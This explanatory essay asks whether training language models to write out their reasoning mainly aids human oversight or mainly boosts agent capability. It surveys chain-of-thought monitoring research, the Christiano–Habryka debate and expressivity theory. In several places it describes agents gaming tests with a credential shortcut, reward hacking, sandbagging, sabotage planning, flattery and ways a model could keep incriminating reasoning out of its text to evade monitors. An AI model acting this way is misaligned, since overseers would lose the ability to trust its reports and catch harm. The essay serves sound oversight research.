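# Does training AI models to explain their reasoning serve human oversight or strengthen autonomous agents?

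## What it means for a model to explain its reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train many current models to write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text to check the model's work. The model can also use it to solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, including long tasks it carries out with little supervision. Researchers disagree about which use the training mainly serves, partly because "explaining" covers several kinds of text, written for different readers and learned in different ways.

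### Tokens, passes and loops

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as whole numbers. To produce each token, the model makes a forward pass, in which it runs the text so far once through a fixed stack of layers and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

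A model has a fixed number of layers, so only so much step-by-step calculation fits into a single pass. Writing gets around this limit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it on the next pass. The paper compares the written text to working memory, and a person doing long multiplication by hand uses writing in much the same way. A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its final answer and can use in reaching it (an early name for the space that holds this text was "scratchpad"). A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

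An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model sends it the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a call for a tool, such as a command to run. If it calls a tool, the software runs the command, adds the output to the model's input and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model ends its turn with a message to the user. The software also includes the reasoning from each round in the next query, so the model works partly from its own earlier reasoning.

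### One repair, three texts

A small job from Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's documentation on how its Claude models reason, makes a good example. A user tells a coding agent that the login test fails once the program has been running for an hour, and asks it to find out why and fix it. The culprit is a login credential that expires and that the program never renews. Suppose the agent's chain of thought runs like this:

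> The test only fails after an hour. The credential lifetime is 3600 seconds, so the cause is probably expiry. I'll check the retry code. It resends the old credential. I could set the lifetime to a day and the test would pass, but then a stolen credential would work for a day too. It's better to renew the credential before retrying. I'll edit auth.py and run the test again.

The purpose of this text is to help the model complete its task. Each line narrows the search or determines the next action, and the text doesn't need to be pleasant to read.

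Once the test passes, the agent tells the user in a summary that the program kept resending an expired credential, that it now fetches a new one first, and that the test passes. The agent writes this summary so that the user can decide whether to accept the change. It leaves out the shortcut it considered and rejected, as most people would.

A week later a colleague asks why the agent didn't make the credential last longer, and the agent writes a paragraph about the risk of theft. This is an explanation in the narrow sense, text written to tell a reader why the agent chose an action. The agent wrote it after making the edit, so it cannot have influenced the edit. It may not draw on the original reasoning either. Anthropic's recent models can still see their reasoning from earlier exchanges by default, but with older models the system removes it when the user sends a new message. An agent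 without that reasoning has only the code and the conversation, so it will reconstruct a reason much as an outsider would, though that reason could still be correct.

The user reads the summary and perhaps the later explanation, but rarely the chain of thought itself. Anthropic never returns the raw text to its customers. They get nothing, a summary written by a different model, or in some cases short progress notes for whoever is watching the agent. The full reasoning is passed along in encrypted form so that Claude can use it at the next step, which makes the model the most regular reader of its own chain of thought.

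The remaining reader is the monitor, a person or model that reads another model's reasoning and actions to spot errors or misconduct. Korbak and colleagues describe automated monitors that flag suspicious activity, which the developer can then block, replace with something safer or investigate. In the login case, a monitor might flag the line about the day-long lifetime and check whether the agent went through with it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes such monitoring as one layer of defense, most useful against harms that require complex reasoning.

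It matters a lot which of these texts a reader has. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that summarizing can remove the hedges and changes of mind that a monitor needs, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. There is some evidence that models are also less open when they answer questions than in their chains of thought. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". This helped monitors, but less so when they saw only the replies and not the chains of thought behind them.

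### What the training rewards

Developers can teach a model to explain by training it to imitate explanations that people have written. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had more than 6,000 online workers explain why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For instance, a sentence saying that someone is holding a stick contradicts one saying that the same person is walking away empty-handed, because holding a stick takes hands. The researchers then trained small networks on these explanations, some to give the answer first and others to give the explanation first.

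A network that chose its verdict first and explained it afterwards was about as accurate as one that never explained anything (84.0% for both), but when its correct verdicts were checked by hand, only about 35% of the explanations were correct. In the other arrangement, one network wrote the explanation and another reached the verdict from that explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.7% in the best version, while the share of correct explanations rose to 64%. These networks were tiny by today's standards, but the contrast still applies, since explaining first resembles a chain of thought and explaining afterwards resembles the answer to the colleague's question. A model can also imitate text written by another, usually stronger, model, which is called distillation. For the login agent, imitation would mean training on many bug reports together with accounts of how somebody found the cause.

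Outcome-based reinforcement learning does not use model explanations. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a simple example. The reward for the version called R1-Zero was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. The format score covered such things as whether the reasoning appeared between the designated markers, and neither score assessed what the reasoning said.

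In this kind of training, a login agent earns the same reward whenever the test passes, even if its notes are gibberish or it took the shortcut with the day-long credential. Korbak and colleagues point out that training therefore shapes the chain of thought in roughly the same way as the network's internal activity, only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. People who want to monitor models see an advantage in this, because training that doesn't reward good-looking reasoning gives a model less incentive to leave out the incriminating parts.

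A developer can also reward the text for its effect on a reader. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions to grade-school math problems that a smaller model could check. In the formal version of their game, a correct solution always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, and the reward for a correct solution increases with how convincing the checker finds it. The model also plays a "sneaky" role, in which it is rewarded for getting the checker to accept wrong solutions, and the checker is trained to reject those solutions. Without a safeguard of this kind, rewarding the reader's approval would encourage persuasiveness as much as clarity.

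*Self-CTRL* (2026) instead judges an explanation by whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do on related inputs. Its example is a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This is a bad rule, but if the statement is accurate, an auditor can use it to predict exactly where the model will go wrong. By this standard, the login agent explains itself well if a reviewer can predict what it would do about the next expired credential.

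### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow a piece of reasoning. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade it from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text in the user's own language that the user can easily follow. They deliberately don't grade whether the reasoning is correct or even related to the answer. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same result. Kirchner and colleagues use a stricter definition of legibility, in which the reasoning must be clear enough that the reader would catch its mistakes.

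Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning matches the process that produced its answer. Emmons and colleagues note that nobody can measure this directly, because nobody can fully interpret a network's internal computation as reasoning. Researchers therefore use indirect measures. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a chain of thought short at each token and force the model to answer. They compare its confidence in its eventual answer at each cut with its confidence after the full text. If the average difference is zero, the written reasoning had no effect. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) instead gives an outside predictor the model's answer and chain of thought for one question, and measures how much the chain of thought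 helps the predictor guess the model's answer to a slightly altered question.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's behavior from the text the monitor can read. OpenAI stresses that it depends on both the model and the monitor. Notes that are useless to a weak monitor can be enough for a strong one.

The login agent shows how easily an explanation can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the agent did set the lifetime to a day because that was the quickest way to pass the test, then wrote fluent notes about renewing credentials. Anyone can follow the notes, but they are false. A monitor that reads only the notes will miss the shortcut, while one that also sees the edited file has a fair chance of catching it. Now suppose the agent made the proper repair, but its notes had shrunk to "3600 exp, rtry no rnw, pch auth". Those notes may be exactly what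 it worked from. The user can't understand much of them, though another model might.

Reasoning that is in plain English and reflects what the model relied on can still mislead a monitor. For example, the monitor may miss a subtle error in an agent's clear argument that its repair is safe when two people log in at once. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when a jury of three OpenAI models judged analyses of security flaws by DeepSeek-14B, an open model. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer for 59 held-out tasks. Its verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while always giving the most common label would have matched 53% of the time. In one case the jury unanimously accepted an account of a memory overflow that could not occur. Experiments on DeepSeek-14B's internal activity gave some evidence that a reasoning step it wrote down affected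 its answers, so the jury's limited grasp of the subject is a more likely explanation for its errors than unfaithful reasoning.

Rambling, incomplete notes are enough to alert a reader to a problem if they include "just raise the lifetime". This is why Korbak and colleagues think a chain of thought can be useful for safety without being a full record.

The properties are still related. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training for faithfulness alone raised legibility scores by 1.5 points on average, while training for correctness alone lowered them by 2.1. But a good score on one property is weak evidence about another, and developers' reporting is incomplete. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five requirements for monitoring: the model must depend on its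 chain of thought for complex reasoning, the text must be readable, it must be faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behavior, and reading the text must work better than watching actions alone. They reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that each of their five indicators appeared in at least one company's reports, but no company covered all five.

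### The dispute

Anyone who wants to build the skills that help people understand and correct AI systems, without equally strengthening agents that act on their own, needs to know whether explanation serves oversight or autonomy. The login agent is hard to classify because its explanation serves both. The line about stolen credentials shows a monitor what the agent considered doing. It also steers the agent to the better repair, and would do so even if nobody were watching.

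One view is that training models to reason in words mainly serves oversight, because it lets people read plans that would otherwise stay inside the network. Another is that it mainly improves problem solving and planning, and that the help it gives human readers is a by-product that may not last. A third view is that more than one skill is involved, since working out an answer and making it clear to someone else are different abilities that developers can train separately.

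## The view that explanation mainly serves oversight

Before reasoning models existed, some researchers hoped that people could follow an AI model's thinking in plain words. Researchers who share this hope mostly accept that writing out reasoning makes models more capable, but they still favor it because it lets people read, edit and stop a model's plans. Some add that developers would find most of the extra capability without safety researchers' help.

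### Visible thoughts

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger of AI escaping human control, offered $1.2 million for transcripts of a fantasy text adventure game. In the game, a player types what a character does and a "dungeon master" writes what happens next. MIRI asked writers to include the dungeon master's thoughts along the way. It hypothesized that training on these transcripts would make language models more understandable "(and perhaps also more capable, though this is not the goal)".

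In MIRI's sample, zombies attack a magical academy on the player's first day. The player hears a shout and asks a roommate, Lior, what it was. According to the thoughts, the shout came from Morven, an aggressive student who has just met a zombie, and Lior recognizes the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. So Lior says it sounded like Morven, a fire mage, and hopes the academy isn't about to burn. If Lior had seen the zombie in the thoughts, Lior's reply would have to change. MIRI distinguished such thoughts from commentary on earlier events in the story because the thoughts were "meant to play an active role in constructing the output". The login agent's working notes differ from its later answer to a colleague in the same way.

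Under MIRI's plan, a full story would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, most of them thoughts, and would take a skilled author around two months. MIRI would pay $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million for the next hundred. It would then retrain a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 to predict the next thought from the story so far, and to write the next passage from the story and that thought. MIRI hoped that an untrained observer could then use the thoughts to predict where the story was going, and that an operator who disliked the story could change it by editing a thought.

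The editing test is the more demanding of the two. If editing a thought changes the story in the expected way, the thought must help determine the story. This answers an objection from one reader of the announcement, who said that a model might produce human-sounding thoughts and a story by unrelated mechanisms, in which case the thoughts would be no evidence of how it wrote the story.

Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that depend on readable thoughts, but wanted evidence on whether AI systems could work this way at all. He also found it plausible that the training would improve models, making their plots more coherent and their fictional worlds more consistent. He noted that the habit would have to spread beyond games to help control much more powerful AI. This is a problem for anyone who wants the understanding without the capability, since a habit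 that spreads to other tasks may also make models better at them. MIRI first tried to run the project in private for this reason. It went public because the work was slow, other groups were publishing similar results, and the likely gains in capability looked modest.

MIRI never got the dataset it wanted. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the project was closing because a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful two years later. Companies soon began releasing models with visible thoughts, but those models had learned to think at length mainly from rewards for correct answers, not from people's written accounts of their own thinking. Their success is therefore weak evidence for MIRI's hypothesis. Those rewards also don't depend on whether anyone can follow the model's thoughts, whereas a dungeon master's annotations are written for people to read.

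### Thinking out loud as a safeguard

By 2022 researchers had found that models did better at math and logic when prompted to reason step by step before answering. Tamera Lanham's *Externalized reasoning oversight* (2022) proposed using this written reasoning to catch models that think about deceiving people or gaining power. For this to work, Lanham wrote, researchers must be able to test whether a model's reasoning is authentic and build models that pass the test, and they must then oversee the reasoning.

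*Process Oversight*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, defines authentic reasoning as reasoning that causes the conclusion instead of justifying it afterwards, includes every critical step, and carries no hidden messages. One commenter doubted that this made the problem any easier, because a reliable test of whether a model's words reflect its internal thinking would nearly solve the whole problem of interpreting neural networks.

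One of Lanham's early ideas for building such models was to use a network with fewer layers. Less calculation then fits into a single pass, so the model has to rely more on what it writes, and the longer text might make up for the lost depth. Another was to train the model against an adversary that tries to read the answer from the model's internal activity while it is still writing. If a model could be trusted to do its reasoning in the text, automated tools could scan that text before each action and block the action if they found something bad. Developers could also train the model on people's approval of its reasoning, though Lanham warned that this might push it to disguise what it was doing.

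Ought, a nonprofit research lab, made a similar bet. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argues for systems built from steps that people understand and supervise directly. Part of the argument is that supervising the steps would especially help AI with long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, where there are often no final results to train on. Ought called this advantage "differential capabilities". So even some people who valued explanation mainly for oversight wanted readable reasoning partly because it would make models more useful.

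The researcher John Wentworth objected that a plan can do terrible harm that its author never thinks about. People have driven many species to extinction, usually as a side effect of something else, such as draining a marsh or spraying a field. A powerful AI might likewise carry out a huge project that makes the world unlivable, and an overseer who read its reasoning would find no thoughts about people. The overseer would have to work out the consequences of a very complicated plan alone. Telling the AI to consider whether its plan kills anyone would cover only that harm, and not the others that nobody thought to ask about.

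The same thing can happen on a small scale. Suppose the login agent renews credentials in a way that locks out a billing program it has no information about. Its notes honestly cover everything it knows, so they don't mention billing.

Lanham replied that the proposal targets reasoning that people would disapprove of, such as plans to deceive or to seize power, and that it could succeed at this while leaving other dangers in place. Lanham also suggested having several different models, all reasoning in the open, look for harmful side effects. Wentworth thought that asking an AI which questions to ask was nearly the same as asking it what to do, which is safe only if the AI already shares human values. Wentworth is right that reading a model's reasoning can't replace understanding its plans. But this is a reason to expect less oversight from the text, not a reason to think that the text serves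 some other purpose better.

In an interview after joining Anthropic, Lanham had become more worried about a different problem, that ordinary progress might produce models that could think for longer without leaving a readable trace. Lanham still thought the work was worth doing, since models were already reasoning in text and nobody could say what would replace it.

### Safer at the same level of capability

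In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, called agents built out of language models an unusually safe route to powerful AI. He meant agents in which each call to the model solves a task a person can understand and passes on the result in a form a person can read.

Such an agent takes one step at a time, and each step is one a person would rate highly given the goal, so the model's sense of what people find acceptable affects every step. The system can also reach a given level of capability with a weaker model at its core. Christiano thought this would make hidden scheming less likely, because he tied that risk to the complexity of whatever developers train end to end, as a single unit, on the final result. Breaking a task into understandable parts also makes it easier to see what the system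 is doing and gives people more places to step in.

Christiano concluded that, at a fixed level of capability, the world is safer the more it relies on agents of this kind and the less it relies on larger models. This conclusion applies only to equally capable systems, so it doesn't cover the possibility that better agents also bring more powerful AI sooner. He had to argue separately that this acceleration would do little harm.

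Christiano estimated the trade-off with a rough calculation. If people neglect the design of agents now, easy improvements will pile up, and someone will make them all at once when investment rises. He guessed that speeding up AI by a day through better agents would slow it by half a day later on, and that a day of safety research is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful. On those figures the trade breaks even, because the half day gained later is worth as much as the full day lost now. But he considered anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible for the later slowdown, so the trade could easily be a net gain or a net loss.

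Even so, Christiano said he would hesitate to accelerate agents deliberately for the sake of safety, and strongly discouraged others from trying. Companies were already pursuing the same improvements, so a safety researcher would add little, and better agents would attract money to AI in general. He also doubted that any one group controlled the outcome. Several people had independently discovered chain of thought within two months of GPT-3's release. If that's typical, neither holding back research on explanation nor promoting it has much effect.

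Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that Christiano was describing a kind of agent that developers were unlikely to build. Auto-GPT, the best-known attempt at the time, didn't really work. Habryka expected companies to train agents end to end in complicated, game-like environments, which would reward whatever planning succeeded, whether or not anyone could follow it. He thought that as models improved, their chains of thought would become less faithful and they would learn to do the same reasoning internally. He also thought agents built this way would be among the hardest kinds of AI to align.

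Christiano answered that models do much better when they are allowed to think for a while, and that they had learned this almost entirely by copying how people reason. He guessed that end-to-end training would add little. He offered to bet on the question, and listed predictions:

- The gap between what models can do with an instant answer and what they can do with written reasoning, tools and smaller subtasks will keep growing.
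- There is about a 50% chance that splitting a task among calls that each see only part of it will help roughly as much as chain of thought does.
- Models trained from end to end on results will still use reasoning steps that look understandable, at least on the surface, and will still use tools built for people.

Habryka was right about the training. Outcome-based reinforcement learning, as in DeepSeek-R1, trains models end to end on results, and it produced the reasoning models that companies now build agents from. Christiano was also too optimistic in expecting agents to become about as useful as people before any serious reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) appeared. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already uses chain-of-thought monitoring to detect reward hacking in its leading models and in agents it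 runs internally. But the use of this monitoring counts in favor of Christiano's third prediction, since it would be useless if end-to-end training had made the reasoning unreadable.

Christiano agreed that chains of thought would become less faithful on questions of any given difficulty, because stronger models can answer more of them without intermediate steps. The two still disagreed about whether the hardest tasks would continue to require readable steps.

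### Why a plan should show up in the text

Two years later, Korbak and colleagues, a large group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, gave two separate reasons to think that they would. The first is based on what models need to do, and the second on what they tend to do.

According to the argument from necessity, very serious misbehavior, such as an AI sabotaging its developer's research or copying itself to outside computers without anyone noticing, probably requires long planning. For example, an agent trying to slip a flaw into a program has to work out who reviews the code, what the tests cover, which flaw would get past both, and what to say if somebody asks about the edit. Each answer depends on the one before. A transformer can do only a limited number of dependent steps in one pass, so a long enough sequence has to go through the written text.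 On a hard enough task, the text therefore contains information that the model is using.

Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to read that information because a model first learns language from enormous amounts of human writing, which leaves it with a strong tendency to use words the way people do. They conclude that current models have the "externalized reasoning property", meaning that on sufficiently difficult tasks, the model must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand it.

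Supporters of this view acknowledge that monitoring a model's written reasoning could fail in several ways. Some harmful acts need very little thought, and there will be more of them as people give AI systems more important jobs. An agent that already controls a payment system, for example, doesn't need a clever plan to empty it. A model might also write out the harmless part of its reasoning while the incriminating part stays inside the network. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) examines how a model could need to write out its reasoning to complete a task and still escape detection. Heavy outcome-based training could make the text less like ordinary English, and new designs could let models think for longer before they write anything.

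The argument from propensity applies to easier tasks, which the model could do without writing down its plan, though it usually writes it down anyway. In tests, models that were about to misbehave have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". One wrote that it was transferring money because of instructions on a website. OpenAI attributes this openness to outcome-based training, which doesn't grade the chain of thought.

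This makes propensity useful but fragile. A model could lose the habit without losing any ability, either because it learns that somebody is reading or because a penalty on length leads it to skip steps. Necessity is harder to avoid, because a model that stops writing out its reasoning also gets worse at the task. For the same reason, Korbak and colleagues warn that a clean chain of thought on an easy task is not strong evidence of safety. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity.

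The propensity argument implies that the text serves overseers almost exclusively, since the model could do without it. Under the necessity argument, which is stronger, the text is informative because the model needs it to solve hard problems. Anyone who relies on that argument therefore has to accept that training in written reasoning makes agents more capable. They can still say that this capability comes with a record people can inspect, while capability gained by other means, such as a larger network, may not.

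### What monitors gain from reading

In December 2025, OpenAI published the broadest attempt up to then to measure whether a model's written reasoning is useful for oversight. It built 13 evaluations of three types, covering 24 test environments.

In intervention evaluations, researchers change something in the model's input and test whether a monitor can tell why the behavior changed. For example, they ask a question many times with a hint pointing to one answer, and many times without it. Suppose the model gives that answer in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. The hint raises the rate by 60 points, so it accounts for about three quarters (60 out of 80) of the runs with the hint that give that answer, and a good monitor should find signs of it in the reasoning.

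Process evaluations use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a math problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the methods in advance, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In outcome-property evaluations, the researchers can reliably tell whether the output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task, and the monitor has to infer this from what it can read.

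The basic score is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of clean cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. With o4-mini, OpenAI also varied how long the monitor could think. Extra thinking improved the monitor's results faster when it could read the reasoning, which matters if weaker models are going to supervise stronger ones. The models OpenAI tested were fairly easy to monitor overall, though not perfectly so.

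The clearest exception was Scruples, a test for models that change their behavior to please the user. Monitors did very badly on it. Flattery takes hardly any planning, so the model may neither need nor tend to write down what it is doing.

Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Thinking for longer also usually improves the model's answers, so on this measure written reasoning serves both purposes at once. Reinforcement learning did not visibly reduce monitorability in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined, and monitorability rose during the early steps of training. OpenAI cautions that two runs are a small sample and that much larger ones could turn out differently.

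During one training run, monitors seemed to get worse at catching sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. Guan and colleagues later found that this apparent drop was noise caused by their scoring, which kept every question where the intervention seemed to have any effect. When the true effect is zero, around half of the estimates will still be positive by chance, so the scoring included questions with no sandbagging for the monitor to find. They now use some of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to score the monitor. This correction removed the drop, but it left too few valid questions to report a result after about step 600, so there is no evidence about monitorability for the later part of the run.

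Guan and colleagues also explain why OpenAI doesn't insist on the kind of faithfulness that Lanham wanted. A model doing long multiplication may leave out that two times two is four. Its written reasoning is then incomplete, but any monitor that can do the same multiplication can follow it. OpenAI therefore cares about faithfulness only where a lapse would mislead the monitor, which gives it something it can measure.

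OpenAI released most of the evaluations in April 2026 and promised to report results for its future reasoning models. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends that other companies publish such results too. Researchers have already used the released tests on DiffusionGemma, a model that drafts and refines many tokens together instead of writing them strictly one at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that it was about as easy to monitor as the corresponding Gemma model, even though its chains of thought were shorter.

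Tests like these use artificial situations, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in real use. They also provide fewer cases to learn from as models misbehave less often in them. The most important limit is that the readers in these experiments were other AI models, so the results support oversight by automated monitors much more directly than oversight by people.

OpenAI's last experiment comes close to testing what Lanham and Christiano proposed. OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much initial training compute as the smallest, and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on math, science and coding. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how easy the models were to monitor when their test scores were equal. A smaller model has to write more to match the score of a large model that thinks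 briefly, because the large model can do more of its work inside the network. OpenAI found that a developer could often get reasoning that was easier to monitor by replacing the large model with a smaller one that thought for longer.

The replacement uses more computing power per answer and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls this the monitorability tax, and says that developers may have to accept it to deploy more capable models safely. The estimate is still rough, because OpenAI trained each size of model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. OpenAI also measured capability on the same kinds of problems it had used in training, and left out how much longer users would have to wait. But a developer who chooses the larger model because it needs less computing power per answer is giving up some oversight for efficiency, even if both models write out their reasoning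 and get the same score.

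## The view that explanation mainly strengthens problem solving and planning

Researchers developed chain of thought because it made models better at hard tasks, and companies have kept it for the same reason. Many people who work on monitoring call it lucky that the text also lets them see what a model is doing. On this view, developers train models to reason in words to get better answers, and any help to people reading the reasoning is a side benefit.

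The history supports this view. MIRI set out to make models understandable but never got the dataset it wanted. The techniques that spread came from researchers who were trying to raise scores. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote that earlier work on explanations mostly tried to make networks easier to interpret, whereas with chain of thought "interpretability is just a side effect". They still counted interpretability among the method's attractions, since the text suggests how a model may have reached its answer and where it went wrong.

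The more serious part of the argument is about why chain of thought remains in use, since a technique's origin doesn't settle what it is good for now. Long reasoning uses more computing power and makes users wait, and companies accept this because the answers improve. If another method gave equally good answers faster or with less computing power, or if unreadable reasoning gave better ones, a developer would need another reason to keep the readable text, and competition would push against keeping it. How far readers can count on having the text therefore depends on why writing helps the model.

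### Why writing helps

A model that answers at once has to finish its whole calculation in one forward pass. When it adds 4,738 and 2,265, it writes the answer from left to right, so it needs the 7 in 7,003 first. That digit depends on the carry from the hundreds column, which depends on the carry from the tens, which depends on the carry from the ones. If the second number were 2,261, the total would be 6,999, so changing the last digit of the question can change the first digit of the answer. The model therefore has to work out every carry before it writes anything, and longer numbers have more carries while the model's number of layers stays the same.

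Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write out the school method in a scratchpad instead. In roughly their format, with C for the carry, the same sum looks like this:

```
4 7 3 8 + 2 2 6 5 , C: 0
4 7 3 + 2 2 6 , 3 C: 1
4 7 + 2 2 , 0 3 C: 1
4 + 2 , 0 0 3 C: 1
, 7 0 0 3 C: 0
7 0 0 3
```

To write the second line, the model adds 8 and 5, writes down the 3 and carries the 1. For the third, it adds 3, 6 and the carried 1, and it continues this way so that no line needs more than one small sum.

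Each line builds on the one before, so writing them out lets the model do more serial computation, meaning steps that have to happen one after another. The model can also look up the carry instead of holding it in its internal activity. Nye and colleagues suggest that this also helps keep small errors from building up, because a written carry is either 0 or 1, whereas a value inside the network can be slightly off.

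This account doesn't require a human reader. People can read the lines above because the researchers copied them from a method people use, but the model would gain as much from any notation it could reliably write and read back.

### What more steps make possible

Theorists have worked out how much difference the extra steps can make in principle, usually by comparing a transformer with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, as the input grows and the number of layers stays the same. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, report that nearly all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). The fixed depth limits how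 many operations such a circuit can do in sequence, though it can do many at once.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated what intermediate tokens add. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model may write before it answers. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve within that allowance. They proved that

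> TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME′(t(n)² + n²)

TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n). TIME′ means the same but ignores logarithmic factors. So a transformer can carry out an ordinary computation using about one token per step, and with t(n) tokens it can't perform much more than t(n)² + n² steps.

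| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, with no known problem where the extra tokens help |
| Proportional to n | Also anything that requires tracking which of a fixed set of states a system is in after a long series of changes |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

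The proof of the first half shows how text can serve as memory. The transformer imitates the Turing machine by writing a token for each step that records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Since there is no actual tape, the transformer works out the current symbol from these tokens. It adds up the recorded moves to get the machine's position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads off the symbol written at that step.

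These results apply to planning as well as arithmetic. Checking whether any series of moves leads from an agent's current situation to its goal amounts to checking whether a path connects two points in a graph. *Let Me Think!* (2025) treats the TC⁰ limit as evidence that a transformer can't answer such questions directly. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, it can answer them if it first writes a number of tokens proportional to the square of the input's length.

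The theory has large gaps. The limits on immediate answers to the harder problems rest on the widely believed but unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open in August 2026. The theorems also describe what a transformer could compute with ideal internal settings, which training may never find.

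Addition is an imperfect example of a problem that must be solved step by step. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, point out that adding numbers modulo a fixed number is in TC⁰, and circuits can also compute the carries of an ordinary sum in parallel. Limited depth therefore doesn't, in principle, prevent a model from doing long addition without a scratchpad. A model that fails at it probably never learned the parallel method, which is harder to learn than the column method.

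Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on three tasks that theorists believe can only be done step by step: following a series of shuffles, squaring a number repeatedly, and working out the output of a circuit gate by gate. Models that wrote out the steps succeeded with only a few layers, while those that answered directly needed many layers or failed altogether. As the theory predicted, shallow models needed the written steps for these three tasks but not for modular addition.

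### From scratchpads to prompts

Nye and colleagues trained models on addition problems of up to eight digits. The models had between 2 million and 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Models with a scratchpad learned the task above a certain size, but even the largest model without one failed. On problems of nine and ten digits, which none of the models had seen in training, larger models with a scratchpad did better than smaller ones, while models without a scratchpad failed completely.

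The scratchpad also helped with less mechanical work. It raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from 31.8% to 50.7% when evaluating polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at a given value of x. A larger model's accuracy at predicting the output of simple computer-generated Python programs rose from 20% to 41.5% when it first wrote down each line as the program would execute it, along with the value of every variable.

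Programs written by people were harder, and the scratchpad needed more training data to beat direct prediction on them. With a few hundred programs to train on, direct prediction solved 10.3% of the tasks and the scratchpad solved 5.1%. When the researchers added about 17,000 programs that the model itself had written, the scratchpad's score rose to 17.3% and direct prediction's fell to 5.1%. Training on still more code raised the scratchpad's score to 26.6%.

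Worked sums give a model more information in training than bare answers do, so a scratchpad might help only by teaching the model more. To test this in a smaller experiment, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and retrained them to give the answer directly. These models did no better than ones that had never used a scratchpad. At least for addition, the gain came from writing out the steps while solving the problem.

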